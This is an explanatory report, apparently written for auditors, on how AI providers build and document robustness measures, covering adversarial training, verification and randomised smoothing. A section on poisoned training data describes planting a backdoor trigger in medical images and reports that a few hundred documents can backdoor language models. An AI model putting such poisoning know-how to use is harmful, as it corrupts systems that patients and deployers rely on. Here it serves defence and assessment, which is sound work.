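# Robustness measures built into AI systems, and how providers document them for assessment

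## What robustness measures are and what an assessor must judge

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually works best on inputs that resemble the ones its developers built and tested it on. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. A robustness measure is a technical safeguard that developers add to the data, the model or the surrounding software to increase robustness. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system also includes the software that prepares the input and acts on the output.

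The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. An assessor is anyone outside the development team who judges the evidence, such as an auditor, a certification body or a public authority. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, expects the provider to build in robustness measures and to give the deployer ways to notice when the system degrades. The deployer's staff need enough training to notice degradation and report back. The assessor must decide, with whatever access the provider grants, whether the provider's evidence supports its statements.

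A hypothetical company supplies hospitals with a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that flags urgent chest X-rays so that a radiologist sees them first. Other software in the product resizes each image and adjusts its contrast before the classifier gets it. The company is the provider, and the hospitals are the deployers.

### Which behaviour, and against which changes

The international standards on neural networks define robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no one could test. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adopts this wording for railway systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides robustness into two questions, "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?"

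The "what" is some aspect of performance, and the right one depends on which errors do harm. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should let nothing harmful through even if it blocks some harmless clips, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alerts if it misses few thieves. Two systems with "stable performance" can therefore have almost nothing in common that matters to an assessor.

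Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, make the definition exact. They name a target T (what must stay stable), a modifier M (what changes), a domain D (the range of changes that count) and a tolerance α (how far the target may move). The target is robust if, for every change m in D,

distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α.

The tolerance should be small for a system that supports clinical decisions, but it can be larger for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The word "robust" alone conveys little, because almost any system qualifies under this formula if its provider picks a narrow enough D or a generous enough α.

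### Faults, shifts and attacks

The changes have three sources. One is faults and errors in the system or its surroundings, which the EU's AI Act also names. AESIA mentions compilers, the programs that translate code for a particular machine. They can reduce numerical precision when a model moves into production, so the same model computes different values.

Another is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

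The remaining source is attack, in which someone makes an adversarial input, one designed to cause an error. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a coloured patch that disabled the component self-driving cars use to perceive motion when it was placed in a scene.

Researchers more often use two categories, natural and adversarial, and the line between fault and shift blurs. For example, a failing detector and a new low-dose protocol can both produce a grainy X-ray. Separating faults from shifts is still useful because the remedies differ. A second copy of the software helps when the first crashes, but not if both copies contain a model that wasn't trained on images from the hospital's new scanner. Attacks need their own category because attackers deliberately search for the worst input, so good results under random noise are weak evidence that a system can withstand them.

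### Measure, test, evidence and claim

If the provider of the invented X-ray classifier adds artificially noisy images to the training data, that is a measure. If its engineers then run the finished system on noisy images not used in training, that is a test. The recorded results are evidence, as are logs, analyses and other relevant documents. The provider's statement that the system tolerates noise is a claim.

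Robustness measures and robustness tests are easy to confuse because both can use the same technique. Adding noise to images is a measure during training and a test afterwards. Similarly, adversarial training changes a model, whereas adversarial testing only examines it. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate the distinction with X-ray machines. Evaluating a fixed model on images from other machines tests its robustness, while retraining it with altered image backgrounds after a poor result is an attempt to improve that robustness.

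Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners about what robustness audits need. Several respondents insisted that having a safeguard does not establish robustness, and one warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". A file that lists measures but no results is evidence of the provider's effort, not of the system's robustness. A passed test is better evidence, but the assessor must still judge whether the test conditions match the claim.

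### Why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

Developers normally set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and report its accuracy on the held-out part. As Freiesleben and Grote explain, this estimates how often the model will err on new data distributed like the data already collected. It does not measure how the model performs on data distributed differently.

Neural networks that classify chest X-rays can perform much worse on images from a collection they weren't trained on. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public image collections, then tested each network on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other three. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative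 one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, scored 0.944 on held-out PadChest images and 0.646 on images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection.

Two networks trained on CheXpert scored almost the same on held-out CheXpert data, at 0.816 and 0.831. On PadChest, the first scored 0.880 and the second 0.543, which is close to guessing. An assessor who saw only the held-out scores would have had little basis for choosing between them, and would have slightly favoured the one that did much worse on PadChest.

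Some of these gaps may have causes other than the images. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and two radiologists who checked a sample disagreed with many of them. Rafferty and Rajan also used a single random seed throughout, so chance may account for part of the difference between any two networks. But they also trained a model to identify which collection an image came from, and it did so almost perfectly. The images therefore contain features that identify their collection and have nothing to do with disease, and a diagnostic model can come to rely on them.

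Some evidence points the other way. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on questions from six datasets, asking each question in 24 variants that differed in wording, worked examples and similar details. They counted a model as robust on a question only if its answer stayed the same across all 24. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and they conclude that robustness largely develops without separate effort once models master a task.

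That is a strong correlation, but it was measured across tasks ranging from easy to very hard. An assessor usually evaluates one system on one task, where the correlation is weaker. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two models whose performance differed by one point scored 78% and 56% on robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also caution that their result may not extend to strong attacks or to changes that alter an input's meaning. High accuracy is a reason to expect some stability under light rewording, but it cannot replace a test of anything harsher.

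### The parts of a robustness claim

A claim that an assessor can check has four parts: an object, a behaviour, a condition and a criterion. For the invented X-ray classifier, the provider claims that the system detects at least 90% of urgent cases on images from the declared scanners, including images with noise up to a stated level. The object is a named version of the system, and the behaviour is detecting urgent cases. The condition covers the scanners and the noise. The acceptance criterion is the 90% threshold, which the provider fixes before testing.

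The claim should list the scanners because images from different machines and protocols can look substantially different, and a network trained on one scanner's images can do worse on another's, as *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) points out. If a hospital buys a scanner that is not on the list, the claim does not cover it.

Even a claim this specific is ambiguous, because the 90% could apply to all images together or to each noise level. Suppose that, of 1,000 urgent cases, 900 are clean and 100 are noisy. A system that detects 846 of the clean cases and 60 of the noisy ones reaches 90.6% overall and passes, but it misses 40 of the 100 noisy cases, the ones the claim was meant to protect. The provider should apply the criterion to noisy images separately.

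A detection rate also does not measure false alarms. A classifier that flags every image detects 100% of urgent cases. Rafferty and Rajan observed something close to this when they tested networks on another hospital's images while keeping each network's decision thresholds fixed. One network trained on CheXpert detected more of the true findings on a Boston collection than on CheXpert images (89.9% against 83.8%), but the share of negative cases it correctly left unflagged fell from 78.6% to 32.3%. The invented claim therefore also needs a limit on false alarms under the same conditions.

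A robustness requirement can set a minimum level of performance under disturbance (a floor) or limit how far performance may drop. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, treats robustness as the difference in a system's correctness with and without a disturbance. By that measure, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 70% to 69% is highly robust, although it would be too inaccurate for a hospital to use. A classifier that falls from 99% to 91% still meets a 90% floor, despite the much larger drop. An assessor therefore needs the undisturbed result to interpret either number.

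### One input or the whole range

A classifier f is locally robust at a particular image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within a small distance ε of x. AESIA gives the example of a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "a car". Local robustness may then require the classifier to give the same label to every image that results from rotating the photograph by 5 degrees. The guarantee applies only to that photograph. It also does not imply that the label is correct, since a classifier that misses a collapsed lung in an image, and still misses it after every small change to the image, is locally robust there.

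Global robustness requires every pair of nearby inputs in the valid range to receive the same label. Hardly any useful classifier can satisfy this literally, because two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different labels. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version, which requires the same label only if the network is highly confident about both inputs.

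AESIA advises providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness as far as the state of the art allows, but global robustness can currently be verified only for small networks. Earlier tools for this handled 15 neurons, the small computing units of a network. Athavale and colleagues reach 500, with inputs of up to 561 numbers, while even a small X-ray image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. For a medical image classifier, an assessor should therefore expect results from many individual images, which the provider has chosen to represent the operating range (the declared inputs, users, equipment and conditions for which the system is meant to work). Such results can support a claim about a rate, like the 90% in the invented example, but cannot rule out a bad input between the tested ones.

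### A robust model inside a fragile system

A model can be robust even when the product built around it is not. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small proof of when stability in one component carries through to the final output. Suppose component g passes its output to component f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). If g gives the same output for x and for a disturbed input x′, then f receives the same input both times and the final answer cannot change. The proof assumes that neither component involves chance and that there is no feedback.

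Stability in the second component gives no such protection. In the invented X-ray system, the contrast software runs before the classifier and might amplify faint grain, so that an image within the stated noise level at the scanner exceeds it on reaching the classifier. Tests of the classifier on ready-prepared images would not reveal this. One practitioner surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues said that failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

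Conversely, a classifier that copes badly with noise may be part of a system that still performs acceptably, because the system detects noisy images and sends them straight to a radiologist. So the assessor has to check whether the claim is about the model or the system, and whether the provider tested the same one.

The table groups the main kinds of measure by where they sit in the AI system. It omits tests and mathematical verification because they examine a system without changing it. The last column lists only each measure's main target, though many measures also help a little with others.

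| Where it sits | Kind of measure | Source of failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cleaning; added examples with noise, blur or other equipment | Faults and errors; distribution shift |
| Model training | Adversarial training; training against the worst small input change | Attack |
| Software before the model | Detection of damaged, unfamiliar or manipulated inputs | All three |
| Software after the model | Confidence estimates; abstention, in which the system declines to decide and passes the case on | Distribution shift; faults and errors |
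| Whole system | Backup components; fallback modes; safe shutdown | Faults and errors |
| Around language models | Input filters; limits on the actions a model can trigger | Attack |
| System in use | Monitoring for change; controlled updates | Distribution shift |

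## Measures in data and training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss. The loss is a score that rises as the model's answers get worse. Developers can make the model more robust by changing the examples it learns from or how they calculate the loss. An assessor can't see either change in the finished product, and so depends on the provider's records.

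### Cleaning, tracing and widening the data

According to Owotogbe and colleagues, robustness work begins during data preparation, when developers check for missing, inconsistent or noisy data and correct it. For the invented X-ray classifier, developers would remove unreadable files and duplicates, and ask radiologists to re-read images with doubtful labels. Duplicates also inflate the test score if the same image is in both the training and the test data.

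Cleaning can go too far if an engineer deletes every grainy image, because the model could have learned from those images to cope with grain. Engineers should remove wrong labels, which mislead the model, but should usually keep images that are merely hard to read, because hospitals will keep producing them.

The provider records each image's hospital, scanner and date, and who or what labelled it. These records matter because images can carry clues to their source, as those in Rafferty and Rajan's study did. For example, if most of the urgent cases come from one emergency department whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner, the model can score well by learning to recognise the mark. An engineer can use the records to compare the share of urgent cases per scanner and spot the problem before training starts.

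Providers widen coverage by collecting images from the scanners, patients and settings that the operating range includes but the data lack. Simply adding more data helps less. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times more data cut the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2% on average, while a tenfold larger model cut it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected collections also beat others trained on much larger, less selective ones, so an assessor learns little from the number of images alone.

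### Adding realistic corruptions

Some conditions are rare or expensive to collect, so developers simulate them. In data augmentation, they alter copies of the training images and keep the original labels. The X-ray provider might add grain, blur or a change in contrast, each at a random strength, every time an image comes up in training. If the grain causes the model to give a wrong answer, the loss rises, and the next update adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

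Altering training images works only if their labels remain correct. Blurring a chest X-ray enough to hide a small collapsed lung makes its label wrong. Flipping an image left to right is harmless for photographs of dogs, but it puts the heart on the wrong side of a chest X-ray.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as the dominant approach to corruption and says it consistently improves robustness. The *robustbench* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an online index of research software, reproduces older scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network scored 94.78% on clean images and 73.46% on images with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A network that used AugMix, a 2020 method that blends several simple image operations, scored 95.08% and 88.82%. There was no sign of a loss on clean images, but the two networks differ in design,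 so augmentation may not explain the whole gain on damaged ones.

### Adversarial training

Random damage seldom hits on the change that would hurt a model most. Adversarial training searches for that change and then trains on it. The developer tries to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x+δ), y) ].

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights. The alteration δ has one number for each pixel, and f_θ(x+δ) is the model's output for the altered image. L is the loss. ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration, usually the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the largest size the developer allows. The "max" selects the alteration with the highest loss, E averages over the data, and the "min" selects the weights that make this average lowest.

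Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set ε to 8/255 and used ten steps of 2/255. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that is a limit of 8 levels and a step of 2. One round runs as follows:

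1. Take a batch of images and add a small random alteration to each. Suppose one pixel starts 3 levels brighter than the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign indicates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel 2 levels in the harmful direction. If brightening does harm, the example pixel is now 5 levels above the original.
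4. Pull back any pixel that has passed the limit. The example pixel reaches 7 on the next step, would reach 9 on the one after, and stops at 8.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Keep the altered images fixed, compute the loss on them with the correct labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

The first five steps are the inner attack, which repeats δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L)), where α is the step size and "clip" keeps δ within the limit. The sixth step is the outer update, θ ← θ − η∇_θ L, where η sets how far the weights θ move. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

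A ten-step training attack finds a harmful alteration to an input, but perhaps not the worst one. A model can therefore resist the attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Certified training closes this gap by minimising a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Results on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each model. It also lists the lower score where a stronger attack has since succeeded. The table gives the top model for each image set.

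| Image set | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 table scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, so adversarial training helps a great deal. But the best model still loses 20 percentage points of accuracy when an attack changes images by at most 8 brightness levels, and the best CIFAR-100 model loses 33.

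These are the leading figures in 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*. The leaderboard may also miss stronger work. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

The score also depends on the attack, so a provider who reports accuracy "under attack" has to name the attack. MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Bunzel still uses the older figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model kept 48.4% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack but only 42.4% against AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images.

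A perfect score on this test may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model tops the CIFAR-10 table, predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Their human study was small, but it is a reason to check that adversarial test images still match their labels.

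### Whether the gains carry over

Hospital images will have kinds of damage that no engineer thought to simulate. To estimate how models will handle such damage, researchers leave some corruptions out of training and test on them. *BIRD* (2025) trained teacher models on 15 types of corruption and tested the student models that learned from them on four others. Two of those four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble the Gaussian noise and defocus blur in the training set, so success on such a test is weak evidence that a model can handle very different damage.

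*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) makes the test harder by adding a second test set of deliberately dissimilar corruptions. When it tries noise as an augmentation, it doesn't use any noise type that appears in the test sets. In 2022, RobustBench's maintainers added 12 corruptions based on the three-dimensional geometry of a scene because of a similar worry that models might have adapted too closely to the older ones.

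Adversarial training can help with some image corruptions and reduce accuracy on others. The RobustBench guide reproduced by Ecosyste.ms compares four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4%, while the three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. According to the guide, adversarial training does help on average across all the corruption types, so an assessor who saw only that average would miss the fog result.

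More recent evidence is also mixed. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on attacked images) made networks more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour. Robustness to one change is therefore a reason to test a related change, but it cannot replace the result of that test.

### What adversarial training costs

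The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner attack. *SORA* (2026) counts 11 forward and backward passes through the network for each batch with a ten-step attack, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Measured running times increase by less. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 3.25 minutes and adversarial training took 18.73, nearly six times as long. On CIFAR-100 the ratio was about 4.5. The paper's method, which attacks only a selected part of the data, cut the CIFAR-100 time from 36.63 minutes to 15.95 and gave higher accuracy under attack.

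Those networks are small. The model at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was trained on 300 million synthetic images, even though the task has only ten classes and tiny images. For a provider of medical software, whether adversarial training is practical may depend on how much computation it requires.

Robust training also reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. Where an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture existed, the robust model was on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. He took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of retraining the models, so differences in training method account for some of the gap.

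The measured accuracy gap between a single robust model and an ordinary one also depends on the baseline. One robust network with the common WideResNet-28-10 design scores 92.44% on clean CIFAR-10 images. That is 2.3 points below the ordinary network of the same design on RobustBench, but 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for the ordinary network. The robust network was also trained on 20 million extra synthetic images, which may have narrowed both gaps.

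### Whether the loss of accuracy is avoidable

One argument that it is unavoidable starts from features that are useful but fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the result informally, and an invented example shows how it works. In the example, the correct answer is either +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the answer 95% of the time. Each of 900 weak features equals 0.1 times the answer, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 900 has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

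If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, the average of the weak features has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into a negative number. A classifier that must withstand the attack therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in one special case, a simple type of model loses some clean accuracy at any ε above zero, even with unlimited data.

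Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, dispute the claim that robustness and accuracy are incompatible. They point out that earlier proofs of incompatibility concerned linear classifiers, which can only separate two classes with a flat boundary. They let the boundary take any shape and found that adversarial training moves it away from the best possible one by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the best boundary is smooth, where ε is the largest change an attacker can make to an input.

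The invented case and the bound are compatible, because the attack in the invented case is twice as large as the signal in each weak feature, while the bound is informative mainly when ε is small. The bound also limits how far the boundary moves, not the number of extra errors. The number of examples it requires grows roughly as (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of inputs and C lies between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1, C = 2 and ten inputs, that is on the order of 10²⁰ examples, and an X-ray image has tens of thousands of inputs.

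*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) traces part of the practical trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the network's last layer. The usual type of last layer reacts strongly to small differences, which helps it tell similar classes apart but also makes it sensitive to adversarial noise. Other remedies change the loss function. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists TRADES among these. TRADES weighs accuracy on clean images against stability near the decision boundary, and the developer chooses the balance.

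Robustness provably reduces clean accuracy in particular settings, and current robust models nearly always show some loss, but the size of the loss varies. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, one ImageNet model beat another both on clean images (79.1% against 69.6%) and under AutoAttack (53.1% against 42.4%). A provider who attributes poor clean accuracy to robustness should support the claim by reporting the clean accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design.

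### Training for the worst-performing group

Adversarial training guards against the worst small change to an image. Group-robust training uses the same idea for the worst-served part of the data. The developer divides the examples into groups and chooses the weights that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

min over θ of max over g in G of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) | g ].

G is the list of groups, g is one of them, and the expectation is the average loss within that group. At every training step, the developer computes each group's loss, gives more weight to the groups with higher losses, and updates the model.

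Suppose the X-ray provider has 9,000 images from fixed scanners and 1,000 from portable ones. Model A has a loss of 0.20 on the fixed scanners and 0.90 on the portable ones, an overall average of 0.27. Model B has losses of 0.28 and 0.40, an average of 0.292. Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is lower, while the group version selects B because its worst group loss is 0.40 instead of 0.90. B would be better for patients too ill to leave their beds, whom hospitals X-ray with portable machines.

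The method protects only the groups the provider has named and labelled. If the model does badly on portable images only when they show children, grouping by scanner won't reveal it. Wrong labels also do more damage under this method, because a group with many of them keeps a high loss, and training gives its errors more and more weight. A large network can also memorise a small group, so that its loss is low in training but higher on new patients. The provider therefore needs enough held-out images from each group to measure the result.

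### Poisoned training data

All these methods depend on data that nobody has tampered with. AESIA's cybersecurity guide (2025) describes data poisoning as inserting malicious or manipulated examples into the training set. The attacker may want to distort the model generally or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces an output the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker could add X-rays of urgent cases that carry a small white square and the label "not urgent". The finished model would do well on ordinary test images but miss any urgent case with the square.

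Experiments with language models in 2025 found that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even in a model trained on billions of words. A provider is therefore not protected just because nearly all its data come from trusted sources.

The first defence is control over what enters the training set. The provider limits who can add or relabel data, logs each change, and stores a checksum for each file. The checksum is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it can reveal later tampering, but not poisoning that happened before the file arrived. Engineers can catch some of that poisoned data by screening for near-identical images with conflicting labels, sources whose labels differ sharply from the rest, and examples that the network represents very differently from others in their class. A careful attacker can make poisoned examples look normal, so a clean screening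 result lowers the risk but does not remove it. If the provider does find poisoned data, the safest remedy is to retrain on a version of the dataset that predates the poisoning.

AESIA also warns of model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model itself. The risk is higher in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together and share changes to its weights instead of data. Taking the median of the proposed changes, rather than their mean, limits how far one dishonest participant can move the result. Attackers can also exploit software libraries and models from other companies. The practitioners whom Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed said a robustness audit should also cover external components and supply-chain dependencies.

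### What the provider must record

An assessor can judge these measures only if the provider kept a record while training the model. For each released version, the record should contain:

- the exact versions of the training, validation and test data, with checksums, sources, and the reasons for removing or relabelling examples;
- every corruption used in training, with its range of severity and the share of images it affected;
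- for adversarial training, how the provider measured the size of a change, the value of ε, the number and size of the attack steps, and the clean accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design;
- for group-robust training, the definition of each group, the number of examples in it and the result for it;
- results on changes that the provider left out of training, listed separately by type and severity.

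The X-ray provider might train its model on images with added Gaussian grain and then report 91% detection on grainy images. If the test images had the same kind of grain, the figure measures performance under a condition included in training. Detection on images with motion blur, or from a scanner missing from the training data, would be better evidence of how the model performs under unfamiliar conditions. The assessor can tell whether a test condition was unfamiliar only if the file lists what went into training.

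## Mathematical guarantees against small input changes

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a model is locally robust at one input, meaning that no change up to a stated size, called the radius, can alter the output there. An attack that finds no such change is much weaker evidence of robustness. VNN-COMP is an annual contest for verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs. Its 2026 edition included 60 tasks, some with harmful changes hidden where ordinary attacks rarely find them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple entrant that attacked with projected gradient descent found no harmful change in any of the 60 tasks, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found one in 45.

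A verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample, or run out of time. Some methods are conservative, so they can fail to certify an input that is robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the chosen radius. The model's true accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy measured with any particular attack.

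### Pushing an interval through a network

Bound propagation replaces each input number with a range, then calculates the range that each layer can produce. Take an invented network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

A positive score means "urgent". At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the score is 0.6. Now let each input move by up to 0.1:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
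2. h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1.
3. h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. The score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. It stays positive, so the answer "urgent" has a certificate.

If the inputs can move by 0.2, h₁ can fall to 0.2 and h₂ can rise to 0.6. The lower bound on the score is then −0.4, and the proof fails. But no permitted input gives a score of −0.4, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and h₂ is highest when x₁ is high, and the calculation bounds h₁ and h₂ separately.

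Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs and split the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score simplifies to x₁, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and the score equals h₁, which is at least 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the certificate holds for changes of 0.2 after all. Researchers call this method branch and bound. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so large networks can take a long time to verify.

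### Training for certification

Certified training builds these bounds into the loss. For each training image, the developer calculates the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others, and penalises the model as if they all occurred together. The resulting weights give tighter bounds, but the penalty is so cautious that it also costs accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes it with the loss from an ordinary adversarial attack:

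L = (1 − κ) · L_attack + κ · L_bound,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the bound.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table shows four of them. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Image set and limit ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
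|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8/255, the certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench keeps under attack. Slow verification explains little of this gap, since the certified network would reach only 36.83% even if every unresolved image turned out to be robust. The main reason is that making the network easy to certify also made it less accurate.

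At 2/255, by contrast, computing time matters a lot. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but so many of its images are unresolved that it might be the more robust of the two. An assessor comparing certified accuracies therefore needs to know the time limits and the share of images left unresolved for each network.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in the 2025 contest described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the main track of 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

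The largest network in that contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 tasks for this network, but some were much easier than others because they ranged from changes to every pixel down to changes to just one. It did worse on two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, proving 123 of 200 tasks within the 100 seconds allowed for each, although these networks had only about 70,000 parameters and the limit on changes was 1/255. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a provider can certify a model. The architecture, the training method and the size of the change matter at least as much.

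Another approach is to design the network so that the proof takes almost no extra computation. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a two-class model gives a score of 0.6 and K is 1, no input change smaller than 0.6 can bring the score to zero. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by building layers from matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. It scales this design to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier models of this kind at a radius of 1. But a provider has to adopt the design from the start, because this approach can't certify an ordinary model that already exists.

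### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier that a provider can run many times. It turns the original into a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at each pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, no change smaller than

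R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 means that a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99. The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p. For that classifier, a change of length d lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half exactly when d = R.

For an invented X-ray with σ = 0.5, the procedure is:

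1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, say "urgent".
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies. Suppose 99,100 of them come out as "urgent".
3. Calculate a lower bound on p by a method that overstates p at most 0.1% of the time. Here the bound is about 0.99.
4. Since 0.99 is above one half, issue a certificate with R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. If the bound were one half or less, the procedure would decline to certify.

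R is a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. A distance of 1.16 is enough to change every pixel in a 224-by-224 X-ray by about 1.3 brightness levels, or to turn any single pixel from black to white. The limits in the table of certified networks use a different measure, the largest change to any one pixel, so the two kinds of radius are not directly comparable.

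The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image, so a provider who certifies 10,000 images this way should allow for about ten false certificates. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5, complete agreement among 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.9, while complete agreement among 100 copies certifies 0.75.

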